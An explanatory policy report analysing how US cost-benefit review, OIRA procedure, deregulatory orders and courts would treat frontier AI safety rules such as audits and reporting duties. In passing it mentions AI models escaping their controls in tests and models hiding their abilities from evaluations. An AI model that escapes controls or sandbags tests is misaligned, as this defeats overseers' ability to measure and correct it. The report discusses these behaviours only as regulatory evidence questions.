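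Gan then shows that a policy of doing safety research first and developing afterwards needs at most 21 per cent more than this minimum. The policy works because computing power grows quickly. If computing power quadruples each year, a company that starts a year late can repeat its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use some of the rest for more safety research. One version of the policy, at the lowest productivity at which it works, leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers lose all of the value of AI services in the first two years, and 13 per cent of it over five years.

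These figures come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. The 75 per cent is much higher than most expert estimates that economists have used. The analysis is more useful for showing that a regulator cannot responsibly promise both safety and a short delay without evidence about safety research. Better evidence would also save money. If the regulator knew that safety research was as productive as the scenario assumes, the cheapest policy of this type would cost customers 4.1 per cent of five-year value.

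### What better information is worth

The value of perfect information is how much the average result improves if officials learn the truth before choosing, compared with the best they can do without it. In the two-probability example at a price of $1 billion, officials who had to choose now would adopt the rule, for an average total of $2.35 billion a year. If they knew who was right, they would adopt it only if the pessimists were right. The average total would then fall to $1.95 billion (half of $3.5 billion plus half of $0.4 billion), so perfect information is worth $0.4 billion a year.

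All of the gain comes from the half of cases where officials would cancel a rule they would otherwise have adopted, saving $0.8 billion each time. Information that would not change the decision is worth nothing in this calculation. If the rule cost $1.6 billion, officials would not adopt it without more information, and knowing the truth would be worth $0.45 billion. The value of knowing peaks at $0.575 billion when the rule costs $1.35 billion and the decision is closest. It is zero when the rule costs less than $0.2 billion, because officials should then adopt the rule whatever the truth is.

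The calculation needs a probability for each state of the world, and experts dispute those probabilities. An agency can repeat it with different probabilities. If it gives the pessimists a 10 per cent chance of being right, perfect information about the $1 billion rule is worth $0.15 billion a year. The agency also needs to judge whether a study could settle the question, since the value of perfect information is an upper limit on the value of any real study.

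### Two opposite arguments from option value

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. Both opponents and supporters of restricting AI rely on it.

ICLE bases its case for waiting on this idea, arguing that officials who write detailed rules now lose the chance to write better ones after seeing what happens in the market. It cites Adam Thierer's finding that prescriptive American telecommunications rules in the 1980s and 1990s delayed digital networks and mobile phones. ICLE would have regulators use the wait to watch how companies test and update their systems, and write rules for the problems they saw. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* similarly urges OMB to make agencies consider how easily they could revoke a rule and what they would gain by postponing it.

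Advocates of restraint apply the same idea to AI. Nobody can recall published model weights, and a society that comes to depend on a technology may not be able to give it up. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that developers should need permission before training a very large model and should have to pass agreed experiments before releasing it. Its precedent is US drug regulation. In 1937, a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people before officials could recover it all. The manufacturer had tested only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. Congress then required companies to show that new drugs were safe. A known laboratory test could detect that poison, but *Certified Safe* lists creating reliable safety experiments as one of the main obstacles for AI.

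The two arguments use the same arithmetic. Consider the $1 billion rule over ten years, without discounting, and suppose the experts settle their dispute after one year. For the case against early release, suppose instead that the disaster can happen only if a company releases a certain model, which would give users $3 billion in benefits a year. The table shows average net benefits over the ten years, in billions of dollars.

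| Decision today | If officials can reverse it after a year | If nobody can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| Wait a year, then decide on the rule | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| Release the model | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Wait a year, then decide on the release | 11.7 | 11.7 |

Waiting is better only when a decision is hard to reverse. This applies to both issuing a rule and releasing a model, so option value alone favours neither side. The relevant question is which one society could more easily undo.

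Some frontier AI rules and releases are easier to reverse than others. The government dropped the AI Diffusion rule within four months, so at least some rules are easy to reverse, though an act of Congress is harder to change and companies cannot recover what they have already spent on compliance. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did when it withdrew two models from every customer at short notice, but it cannot withdraw open weights. Option value therefore gives more support to caution about open-weight releases than to a general delay. But withdrawing a model does not undo a disaster that has already happened, and if that disaster could cause far more than $100 billion in harm, even a reversible release may be a mistake.

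All of these numbers depend on the experts settling their dispute within a year. If they learn nothing, waiting loses a year of average benefits. Disaster-free years alone would provide very little evidence. After ten of them, the chance that the pessimists are right would fall only from 50 to 38 per cent, because even at a 5 per cent yearly risk, ten years without a disaster are more likely than not. It would take 14 disaster-free years before dropping the $1 billion rule had the higher expected value.

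### Models of gradual adoption

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, build the case for restraint on this slow kind of learning. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become. A sector should adopt the new technology when:

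αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O ÷ (ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N ÷ (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now. Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss. μ is the current belief that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is the long-run loss from being stuck with the new technology, where δ measures the damage, ρ is the discount rate, and g_N and g_O are the growth rates with the new and old technologies.

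Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the estimated probability that the technology is disastrous, so more sectors should adopt it over time. In the main example, μ starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster, if one is coming, would take 20 years on average to arrive. Ten years without one lower μ to about 13 per cent, and forty lower it to about 3 per cent. If the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60. Faster growth lengthens the wait because the technology also becomes more dangerous faster, and when its benefits lie mostly in the distant future, a short delay sacrifices relatively little of them.

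In the model, companies adopt the technology too early because they ignore part of the damage to others. A separate tax for each sector could correct this. If that is impractical, the government can still improve the outcome by letting low-risk sectors choose when to adopt and making high-risk sectors wait.

Some assumptions in the example make the losses from waiting look small. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so society at first loses nothing by not using it, which is no longer true of AI. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors adopt the technology. They acknowledge that early use might reveal dangers or teach people how to use the technology safely, which would favour experiments in a few sectors. If officials learn mostly from real use, slowing adoption also slows learning. The model concerns where people use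 a technology, so it supports limits on using AI in power grids, for example, better than it supports limits on training new models.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a regulator caps how far a company may scale up its technology in each period, and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives from use or from the passage of time. The regulator sets the cap where it would stop if it ran the company itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this gives the best guaranteed result whatever extra information the company has. The company is at least as eager to expand as society, so if it expands less than the cap allows, it probably has a good reason, and society benefits too.

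This is a good argument for a cap that moves with the evidence. But the regulator must still calculate its own best path, starting from a probability of danger that everyone in the model shares. The cap protects society from a company that knows more than the regulator, but it doesn't resolve the dispute between the pessimists and the optimists.

### Reporting rules as a way to learn

A reporting duty may prevent little harm directly and still be worthwhile if officials make a better decision because of it. Its value depends on how accurate the reports are.

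Suppose developers' reports would point to the correct group of experts 80 per cent of the time. If they pointed to the pessimists, officials would adopt the $1 billion rule, for an average net gain of $1.04 billion a year. If they pointed to the optimists, officials would drop the rule, because its average benefit would be $0.66 billion, less than its $1 billion cost. Each result is equally likely, so the average gain is $0.52 billion a year, compared with $0.35 billion without the reports. The reports are therefore worth $170 million a year. The high industry estimate for the Commerce Department's proposed developer reports was about $12 million a year.

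But if the reports were right only 60 per cent of the time, they would be worth nothing. Officials would adopt the rule even after a reassuring report, because the rule's average benefit would still be $1.12 billion. In this example, the reports can change the decision only if they are right at least 65 per cent of the time.

Developers have reasons to report inaccurately. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) notes that the people best placed to discover a technology's harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, so they have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully. Spot checks or outside audits would make the reporting duty more expensive, but they could make otherwise worthless reports useful.

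If the chance that officials would act on the reports is only one in five, the reports are worth $34 million a year instead of $170 million. That still exceeds $12 million, but the margin could disappear once the agency counts the risk of a leak. The reports also have to arrive before the decision, or while officials can still reverse it.

Sunstein quotes the 2003 Circular A-4's warning that deferring a decision to collect data also has costs. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* says the 2023 draft suggested collecting the data as part of the regulatory action. Collecting data this way often seems better for frontier AI. If officials can repeal the $1 billion rule after a year, adopting it now with a reporting requirement is better than waiting, as long as the reports are good enough. If they cannot repeal it, they could start with the reporting requirement alone.

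A rule justified mainly by the information it would produce should require information that bears on the disputed probability. Reports of how often models escape their controls per thousand tests might help show whether the pessimists or the optimists are closer to the truth. A yearly statement that a company takes safety seriously would not, so requiring one would be hard to justify even at a very low cost.

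## What the reviewing office does and what it discloses

Once an agency has estimated a rule's costs and benefits, it must get the rule through OIRA review. The office is small, but it can change or delay almost any significant rule, and outsiders often cannot tell what it did.

### From submission to decision

Under the White House's *Executive Order #12866*, an agency tells OIRA which of its planned rules it considers significant, and OIRA has ten working days to add others. When a draft is ready, the agency sends OIRA the text, an explanation of why the rule is needed and an assessment of its costs and benefits. For a rule with a large economic effect, it must also assess the reasonable alternatives and explain why it rejected them.

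OIRA then circulates the draft to every relevant agency and White House office, and passes their edits to the agency that wrote it. Revesz, who was running OIRA at the time, describes this process in *Managing Regulatory Review in the Biden Administration* (2024). The White House had seven policy offices in 1981 and fifteen by 2024. For a frontier AI rule, the readers would probably include the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the president's economic and science advisers. Disputes that staff cannot settle go to more senior officials and, if necessary, to the president. Only the head of OMB or of an affected agency can ask the president to decide, so a company that loses an argument at OIRA cannot formally appeal.

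Outsiders can ask OIRA for a meeting during its review of a rule. Only OIRA's administrator or a designated official may discuss the rule with them, and OIRA must invite the agency to the meeting. In guidance from the Biden years, OIRA (2023) declined to set fixed time slots for these requests. It cannot grant a meeting once it has finished a review, and may cancel a booked one if it finishes early. This favours companies that can pay someone to watch for new reviews.

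OIRA usually has 90 days to review a rule. The head of OMB can extend this once, by up to 30 days. The agency head can also request an extension, and the order sets no maximum length for it. If time runs out and OIRA has not returned the rule, the agency may publish it. Few agency heads would do so against the White House's wishes, since the president can usually fire them.

OIRA reviews repeals faster than new rules. In October 2025 OMB set presumptive limits for reviewing deregulatory actions of 28 days for those that need a factual record and 14 days for the rest, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives*. OIRA could therefore take three months to review an AI audit rule and later clear its repeal in four weeks.

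A review usually ends with OIRA clearing the rule, with or without changes. The agency may instead withdraw it, or OIRA may return it with a written explanation of which part of the executive order the rule fails to satisfy.

### What the public gets to see

| Information | Who must publish it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Which rules are under review | OIRA | During the review |
| Meetings and calls with outsiders: dates, names and subject | OIRA | During the review |
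| The draft that the agency submitted, and its analysis | The agency | After it issues the rule |
| Substantive changes during review, and those that OIRA suggested | The agency | After it issues the rule |
| Documents that OIRA and the agency exchanged | OIRA | After the agency issues the rule or announces that it will not |

During the review, outsiders learn little about the draft. An entry in OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) gives the rule's title and stage, the date OIRA received it, any legal deadline and whether its economic effect is large. Someone who asks for a meeting about a first draft has to guess what it contains, unless an official has told them.

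OIRA narrowly interprets the disclosure duties that apply afterwards. It sometimes reads drafts before an agency formally submits them, and has said that it can have its greatest influence at this stage. Yet OIRA told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that agencies need to document only the changes made during formal review. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objects in *OMB Violates President's Executive Order on Transparency in Rulemaking* that the order does not distinguish between formal and informal review. The order's text partly supports each side. One duty covers changes to "the draft submitted to OIRA", which fits OIRA's reading, but another covers every change made at OIRA's suggestion, without specifying when.

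OIRA's policy has been to disclose only the documents exchanged by its branch chiefs and more senior officials. That leaves out most documents, because they pass between agency staff and OIRA's desk officers, who handle individual rules and rank below the branch chiefs. Nobody has to explain why an agency withdrew a rule.

GAO has checked compliance several times. GAO's *Regulatory Reform* (1998) found that four agencies had complete public records of the changes made during review for about 26 per cent of 122 proposed and final rules, partial records for 30 per cent, and none for 44 per cent, though some rules in the last group may not have changed. GAO's *Rulemaking* (2003) found complete records for between 45 and 62 per cent of 85 rules, depending on the requirement checked. This may be an improvement, but the two studies covered different agencies.

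OMB has resisted most of the remedies. It adopted one of GAO's eight recommendations from 2003, to make the meeting log clearer, and rejected the others on the grounds that GAO had not shown a need for more disclosure. It adopted none of the four in GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), which would have defined a "substantive" change and required agencies to say which changes came from OIRA. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2016) counted 25 recommendations to OMB across seven reports and found that OMB had adopted nine. OMB may reasonably worry that staff would write less down if they expected it to be published, but that does not explain why an agency can't say which changes OIRA suggested.

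### How often review changes a rule

OIRA seldom blocks rules outright. Susan Dudley, who ran the office under George W. Bush, reported in 2022 that agencies withdrew about 6 per cent of the rules they submitted and that OIRA returned fewer than 1 per cent. The rate of returns depends on who runs the office. John Graham, who also ran it under Bush, returned 14 rules in 2001, more than OIRA had returned in the previous seven years combined, but only four in 2002. These figures leave out rules that agencies softened or never submitted because they expected OIRA to object.

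Changes are much more common. In its 2003 study, GAO judged that OIRA had significantly affected 25 of the 85 rules, for instance by changing their scope or estimated costs. GAO drew the 85 from about 400 rules that had been changed, returned or withdrawn over one year, so the share among all reviewed rules was probably lower. The Congressional Research Service (2004) notes that OIRA most often affected the explanatory text that comes before a rule. Such edits can still matter because companies and judges use that text to interpret the rule.

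Outside parties had contacted OIRA about 11 of the 25 rules. In seven of those cases, OIRA's suggestions resembled what the outsiders wanted, but GAO could not tell whether the contacts had made a difference. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 reviewed rules and found that rules were more likely to change during review when interest groups lobbied, particularly when only business groups did. Lobbying by public interest groups alone had no similar association with change. This does not prove that lobbying caused the changes, since companies may lobby hardest on rules that officials are already inclined to rewrite. Better records would help settle the question, but OIRA's database puts most changed rules into one category, whatever the reason for the change, and OMB rejected GAO's request to divide that category.

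*Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control* (Bolton, Potter and Thrower, 2016) found from OIRA's records that reviews took longer when the office had fewer staff, so a long review is not necessarily a sign of political opposition. Curtis Copeland's 2013 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies government procedure, showed that reviews took an average of 51 days from 1994 to 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. Senior agency staff told him that the causes included staff shortages, but also the White House's reluctance to issue controversial rules before the 2012 election.

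A 140-day review would use more than three-quarters of the 180 days the FRONTIER Act allows for each of its rules.

### Coordination or political control

Former officials disagree about what OIRA mostly does. In a 2013 article on the office's "myths and realities", Sunstein says that it collects information from around the government. He says that costs and benefits are usually not the main issue in a review, and that staff spend much of their time on other agencies' concerns. Revesz agrees with Sunstein, and denies that review delays or weakens rules. He thinks it saves time by settling disputes and stopping agencies from working against each other.

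Lisa Heinzerling, who led the Environmental Protection Agency's policy office early in the Obama administration, describes the same process from the agency's side in *Inside EPA* (2014). She writes that deadlines no longer meant anything, that rules failed review, sometimes for mysterious reasons, and that OIRA did not follow most of the disclosure requirements or let agencies follow them. As a result, the public could not tell who had made a decision.

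The best-known dispute concerns a stricter limit on ozone pollution, which the Obama administration abandoned in September 2011. Goodwin writes in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* that leaked documents and whistleblowers later revealed that industry groups had threatened, at a meeting with OIRA, to use the rule against the president's re-election. OIRA's public letter returning the draft, signed by Sunstein, gave policy reasons, such as a review of the standard already due in 2013. Both accounts could be true, because a return letter gives the reasons that officials are willing to defend in public. Even full compliance with the disclosure rules would not reveal the others.

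GAO's findings support Heinzerling's point about secrecy better than they support the idea that OIRA is always hostile to regulation. Coordination would be useful for frontier AI, since the Commerce Department might otherwise write a security standard that conflicts with one from the Defense Department. But the meetings that resolve such conflicts also give the White House a chance to weaken a rule for political reasons, and the public record seldom shows which happened.

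### The ten-for-one order and the cost cap

President Trump's Executive Order 14192, from January 2025, adds a test that does not count benefits. For each new regulation, an agency must identify at least ten to repeal, and the savings from those repeals must cover the new regulation's costs. The order also required the total cost of new and repealed rules in fiscal year 2025 to be "significantly less than zero". From fiscal year 2026, the head of OMB gives each agency a yearly cost allowance, which can be negative. An agency may exceed it only if the law requires the rule or the head of OMB approves in writing.

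*Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025) applies the offsets to significant final actions that impose costs. Clark also reminds agencies that Executive Order 12866 still applies, so they must keep assessing benefits. A rule's benefits must therefore justify its costs, which must also fit within the allowance.

The ten repeals are the easier part of the requirement. A cabinet department counts as a single agency, so Commerce could offset an AI rule by repealing ten obsolete fishing rules, and withdrawn guidance also counts. OIRA reported 129 deregulatory actions for every new regulation in the administration's first eight months, and savings of $211.8 billion. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) shows that OIRA counted 646 deregulatory actions of every kind but only the significant new regulations, of which there must have been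 about five. Of the 646 actions, 428 were guidance documents, policy letters and internal materials. The Treasury claimed 61 per cent of the savings without repealing any rules through rulemaking, and many of the documents it cancelled concerned tax provisions that Congress had already abolished. OIRA did not publish the calculations for individual actions, so outsiders cannot check the total.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group that favours deregulation, counted 59 significant deregulatory actions and 28 significant regulatory ones in the first half of 2026 (*The Regulatory Costberg is melting*, 2026).

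It is less clear how many rules the order has prevented. Agencies issued 43 final rules with large economic effects in 2025, compared with 70 in Biden's first year and 54 in Obama's, but they would have issued fewer anyway under a president who dislikes regulation. When GAO later asked five agencies about a similar two-for-one order from Trump's first term, three said they had not needed to postpone any rules, though the Coast Guard had set aside 13 projects.

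A binding cost cap is especially hard on rules with uncertain benefits. Suppose the allowance is so tight that OMB approves only rules that return at least $3 for each dollar of cost. A road safety rule that costs $200 million and prevents $700 million of well-documented injuries would pass. The audit rule in the break-even example also costs $200 million, and removes a tenth of the risk of a $1 trillion disaster. It would normally be worthwhile if the yearly probability of disaster were at least 0.2 per cent, but under this cap the probability would have to be at least 0.6 per cent. If the agency's own range is 0.1 to 1 per cent, the rule passes the ordinary test across most of that range but the stricter test across less than half of it. An agency asking for an exception could also defend crash records more easily than a disputed probability.

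The bias is worse for repeals. Repealing the audit rule would count as a saving of $200 million a year. If the true probability of the disaster were 1 per cent, the repeal would also add $1 billion a year of expected harm, which the cap does not count. Reviewers applying Executive Order 12866 should catch this mistake, but only if someone has estimated the harm.

A cap also gives agencies a reason to underestimate costs. If Commerce counted $4 billion in costs from delayed AI models, it would need $4.2 billion of savings to offset the audit rule, but only $200 million if it left the delay out.

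### Rules for national security

Executive Order 14192 exempts regulations "issued with respect to" national security, homeland security, military and foreign affairs functions. Clark's guidance narrows this exemption, whose wording alone seems broad enough to cover many frontier AI rules. To qualify, a rule needs an impact analysis showing that better security is its main direct benefit. For a binding rule, OIRA and the agency must also agree that the agency has "good cause" to skip the public comment period. Good cause normally means that waiting for comments would be impracticable or harmful.

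A rule on safety frameworks would probably not meet this condition after months of public comment, even if its only purpose was to keep model weights from foreign spies. The exemption therefore gives agencies a reason to avoid public comment, which seems bad for frontier AI because developers and outside researchers hold much of the evidence.

The FRONTIER Act's rules might also escape the cap because the bill orders Commerce to write them by a set deadline, and the cap does not block a rule that the law requires. But Congress would not be requiring strict rules, so OMB could still push for the cheapest version that satisfied the statute.

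Under Trump's order, an agency acting on its own initiative would also generally need written approval from the head of OMB to issue a rule that is missing from the latest Unified Agenda, the government's list of planned rules. By mid-2026 the administration had skipped two editions of the agenda, so most new ideas for rules would need that approval.

### Would review stop a frontier AI rule?

In mid-2024, cost-benefit analysis seemed unlikely to lead the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) to block or change a frontier AI rule. OIRA rarely blocked anything, and when a president wanted a rule, political support usually overcame doubts about the analysis. Bridget Dooling, a former OIRA official, says that staff call this "getting rolled". Most analyses also contained too little information to justify changes. In a sample of 167 rules with large economic effects from 2015 to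 2018, Cecot and Hahn found that only 22 per cent quantified at least some costs and some benefits. OIRA has most influence over the details of narrow technical rules with good data, and a frontier AI rule would probably be broad and have poor data.

Several premises of this argument have changed:

| Mid-2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The White House broadly favoured new regulation | Agencies must offset the cost of new rules |
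| Full analysis began at $200 million a year | It begins at $100 million |
| Agencies followed the 2023 Circular A-4 | They follow the 2003 text |
| Independent agencies were outside OIRA review | OIRA reviews their significant rules |

The lower threshold probably matters least, because many AI rules would be above both figures or below both. The change of president matters most, because if political support protects a rule from a critical review, a rule without that support could get one even if its analysis is good.

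A thin analysis no longer gives an agency much protection from OIRA. OIRA once had little basis for challenging a rule if the agency had not compared its options in numbers. To enforce a cost cap, it needs only the compliance cost, which is the one figure agencies usually have.

The number of rules stopped is also too narrow a measure of the influence of review. The White House could leave a frontier AI rule in place but raise its spending threshold until it covered only two companies, or let developers choose their own auditors. In either case, the statistics would count the rule as cleared by OIRA.

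Cost-benefit analysis by itself seems unlikely to stop a frontier AI rule. But a president who opposes the rule could use central review to stop it, and might cite the analysis as the reason.

This kind of influence is easier in the AI industry because the FRONTIER Act's strictest duties would fall on perhaps five companies, each of which can afford its own lawyers and economists for a meeting at OIRA. The companies might disagree, since a careful developer could gain from a rule that made its rivals spend more on safety. If they did agree, Haeder and Yackee's results suggest that public interest groups would find it hard to match their influence.

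Outsiders can easily spot the companies in OIRA's meeting log because there are only five and their names are well known. But the log doesn't cover contacts with the rest of the White House. Other presidential advisers have to put outside contacts about a rule on the record only when a dispute has formally gone to the president or vice president. The chief executives who signed the September accord with Trump can presumably give the White House their views without meeting with OIRA.

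Goodwin warns that the White House could go further and exempt individual companies instead of weakening a rule for everyone. His example is the SANDBOX Act, a bill from Senator Ted Cruz that would let the White House science office waive existing rules for particular AI businesses. The industry has a handful of leading developers, so a few waivers could remove most of a rule's effect.

A lack of technical expertise is another problem. OIRA had 55 full-time staff in 2003 and only about 50 in 2021, and they review hundreds of rules a year on subjects from tobacco to aircraft repair. They can check whether an agency discounted its costs correctly, but few are likely to know whether a proposed test would catch a model that hides its abilities. They would have to rely on other agencies or the developers.

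If the evidence is classified, OIRA staff with security clearances can read it, but the public record will have gaps. An agency might disclose that it removed a testing requirement at OIRA's suggestion but be unable to say why. Outsiders could not then tell whether the removal had a sound security reason or was a favour to a developer.

The pace of AI development affects some rules more than others. A duty to report incidents should still make sense after two reviews and a comment period. A rule that names particular tests could be out of date by the time OIRA clears it, because developers may have released new models that pass those tests easily or need different ones.

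### The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board

The European Commission separates two jobs that OIRA combines. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, set up in 2015, judges the quality of impact assessments, while other parts of the Commission negotiate the content of the law. Commission officials and outside experts serve on the Board full time. A proposal normally needs a positive opinion from the Board to go ahead, though the Commission's political leaders can override a negative one.

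The Commission publishes the Board's opinions when it adopts the proposal, so anyone can read why the Board rejected the first assessment of the AI Act and compare its criticisms with the revised version. OIRA must publish a reasoned criticism only when it returns a rule, which it almost never does. Its other comments are scattered among edited drafts and emails, many of which it does not release.

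The Board's opinion also comes out at a better time, before the Parliament and the Council debate the law, so legislators can use it. In the United States, the record of OIRA's changes to a proposed rule would be most useful during the comment period, but OMB rejected GAO's recommendation that agencies put that record in the public file within a reasonable time.

A published opinion shows whether the analysis was weak, but not whether a commissioner's office changed the proposal for political reasons. Officials in Brussels can also avoid the Board's criticism by not writing an assessment, much as officials in Washington can avoid OIRA review by sending a letter instead of issuing a rule.

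## How courts examine the analysis

A company that loses an argument at OIRA has no formal appeal there, but it can sue the agency once the final rule is out. An advocacy group that thinks the rule is too weak can also sue if the rule harms its members. The judge checks whether the agency obeyed the statute and gave adequate reasons for its choices, but does not redo the cost-benefit analysis.

### How an analysis ends up in court

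A challenger cannot win in court just by showing that the agency violated Executive Order 12866. The order is an instruction from the president to executive officials, and it states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If the Commerce Department skipped the cost-benefit analysis for an audit rule, OIRA could object, but a developer would need another legal ground to challenge the rule in court.

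One such ground is a statute that requires the agency to consider costs and benefits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for example, must consider how its rules affect efficiency, competition and capital formation.

Without such a statute, a challenger can rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which tells courts to set aside agency actions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained this standard in the *State Farm* case of 1983. A rule fails if the agency:

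- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence
- reached a conclusion too implausible to be a matter of expert judgement

Judges may not replace the agency's judgement with their own. In another case that year, the Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

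If an agency relies on a cost-benefit analysis to justify its rule, the analysis has to meet this standard too. According to *Judicial Review of Agency Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Cecot and Viscusi, 2015), the agency can't defend a weak analysis by pointing out that no statute required one.

Opponents of a rule can also use the analysis as evidence. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck down graphic health warnings on cigarette packets. The government had estimated in its own analysis that the warnings would cut the smoking rate by 0.088 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The court applied a stricter test than usual because the warnings forced companies to convey a message, and it later overruled part of that decision. A duty to publish safety frameworks also compels speech, so a frontier developer might try a similar argument.

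### Four decisions

*Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011) is the decision agencies fear most. The SEC had required companies to list shareholders' board candidates alongside their own. National Law Review's *Appeals Court Vacates SEC's Proxy Access Rule* explains that shareholders qualified if they had held at least 3 per cent of the voting stock for three years. Two business groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule.

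*D.C. Circuit Strikes Down SEC's Proxy Access Rule* quotes the court's complaint that the SEC had "inconsistently and opportunistically framed the costs and benefits". When the SEC described the benefits, it assumed that shareholders would use the rule often, but when it estimated the costs, it assumed they would use it rarely. It also failed to estimate what companies would spend on opposing shareholders' candidates, although data from earlier contested elections existed.

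In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court reviewed limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. The Clean Air Act told the EPA to regulate these emissions if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The EPA made that finding without considering cost, which it planned to weigh later, when it set the limits. Its separate impact analysis put the cost at $9.6 billion a year and the measurable benefits of cutting the targeted pollutants at $4 million to $6 million a year. The equipment used to meet the limits would also reduce other pollution, a benefit worth at least $37 billion a year.

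The justices held, by five votes to four, that the EPA had to consider cost before deciding that regulation was appropriate. They did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis or decide whether the side benefits counted. The limits stayed in force while the EPA wrote a new finding.

This decision could affect the FRONTIER Act, which does not explicitly require a comparison of costs and benefits for most of its rules. The U.S. House text tells the Under Secretary to review the rule on safety frameworks every year and update it as "necessary or appropriate". A developer could argue that *Michigan* requires the Under Secretary to consider cost to some extent in each update. The argument is weaker for the first version of the rule, because the bill orders the Under Secretary to issue it.

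The D.C. Circuit accepted unquantified benefits in *Investment Company Institute v. CFTC* (2013). After the 2008 financial crisis, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) required more investment funds to register and disclose data about their trading. The industry complained that the agency had not quantified this data's value in preventing another crisis. The court upheld the rule, holding that the law "does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". The statute required the CFTC only to consider costs and benefits, and it could do so in words. A reporting duty for frontier developers would have a similar purpose, so this may be the most useful precedent for an AI agency.

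The two D.C. Circuit decisions can be reconciled. The SEC neither used the cost data it could have obtained nor explained why it couldn't estimate those costs. The CFTC, by contrast, could not have measured how much its data would reduce the chance of a financial crisis, and it explained that benefit as well as it could.

Courts have also objected when agencies leave out benefits. In 2008, a federal appeals court in California rejected fuel economy standards because the government had given no dollar value to reducing greenhouse gas emissions. Officials pointed out that experts disagreed about the value, but the court answered that it was "certainly not zero". An agency regulating AI that counted developers' costs in dollars but gave no value to preventing disasters might lose for the same reason.

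### What *Loper Bright* changed

For forty years, under the 1984 *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find the agency's reading persuasive. Congress can still leave a choice to the agency.

The decision left in place the arbitrary-and-capricious standard for reviewing facts and policy choices. Suppose a developer trains a very large model and lets only its own staff use it. A judge would decide, without deferring to Commerce, whether that model is "used in interstate or foreign commerce", as the FRONTIER Act's definition requires. The judge would still defer to Commerce's estimate of how dangerous the model is.

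*The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*, a count of early results by the pro-regulation advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, reports that agencies won 57 per cent of disputes about the meaning of their statutes, compared with about 70 per cent under *Chevron*. Agencies did best when the court found that Congress had meant to give them discretion. The FRONTIER Act gives the agency discretion fairly clearly when it tells the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

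Agencies' win rates in court are hard to interpret because a change in the law also changes which rules agencies write and which cases their opponents bring. *Deference Realities* (2026), which draws on about 500,000 published decisions, found no consistent link between those rates and the deference doctrine in force. *Loper Bright* will probably, therefore, have little direct effect on how courts treat a cost-benefit analysis.

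### How often analyses fail

Cecot and Viscusi examined 38 appeals court decisions that dealt with an agency's cost-benefit analysis. The courts upheld the analysis in full in almost 60 per cent of the cases and criticised at least part of it in about 40 per cent. They did not always strike down a rule when they criticised its analysis, since judges often excused errors that would not have changed the outcome.

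The courts objected when an agency left out an important cost, benefit or alternative, used unreasonable assumptions, or hid how it got its numbers. They struck down only one rule in the sample solely because of its assumptions.

The sample is small, and more than half of it concerns the EPA or the Department of Transportation. It also covers only rules that somebody challenged and then appealed, so the 40 per cent figure is not the chance that a new rule will run into legal trouble.

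Bull and Ellig (2018), in *Statutory Rulemaking Considerations and Judicial Review of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, studied 33 appeals court opinions. Courts examined the analysis much more closely when the statute listed specific costs and benefits, or told the agency to choose a particular kind of option, such as the least restrictive one. When the statute only said "consider", some courts were just as strict and others deferred almost completely. The FRONTIER Act lists no specific costs or benefits for an audit rule, so the result could depend heavily on the judges.

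Courts can disagree about the baseline. Under the Endangered Species Act, one appeals court rejected an analysis that counted only the cost of protecting a habitat beyond that of existing protections. Another court later accepted the same method. A developer and an agency could similarly disagree about whether to count the cost of safety work that state laws already require.

### A frontier AI audit rule in court

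No court has reviewed a rule of this kind, so what follows is inferred from the decisions above. The audit rule described earlier, for example, costs $200 million a year and removes a tenth of the risk of a $1 trillion disaster. The agency's only evidence about that risk is expert judgement that the disaster has a 0.1 to 1 per cent chance of happening each year.

| Issue | Record that would probably survive | Record that would probably fail |
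|---|---|---|
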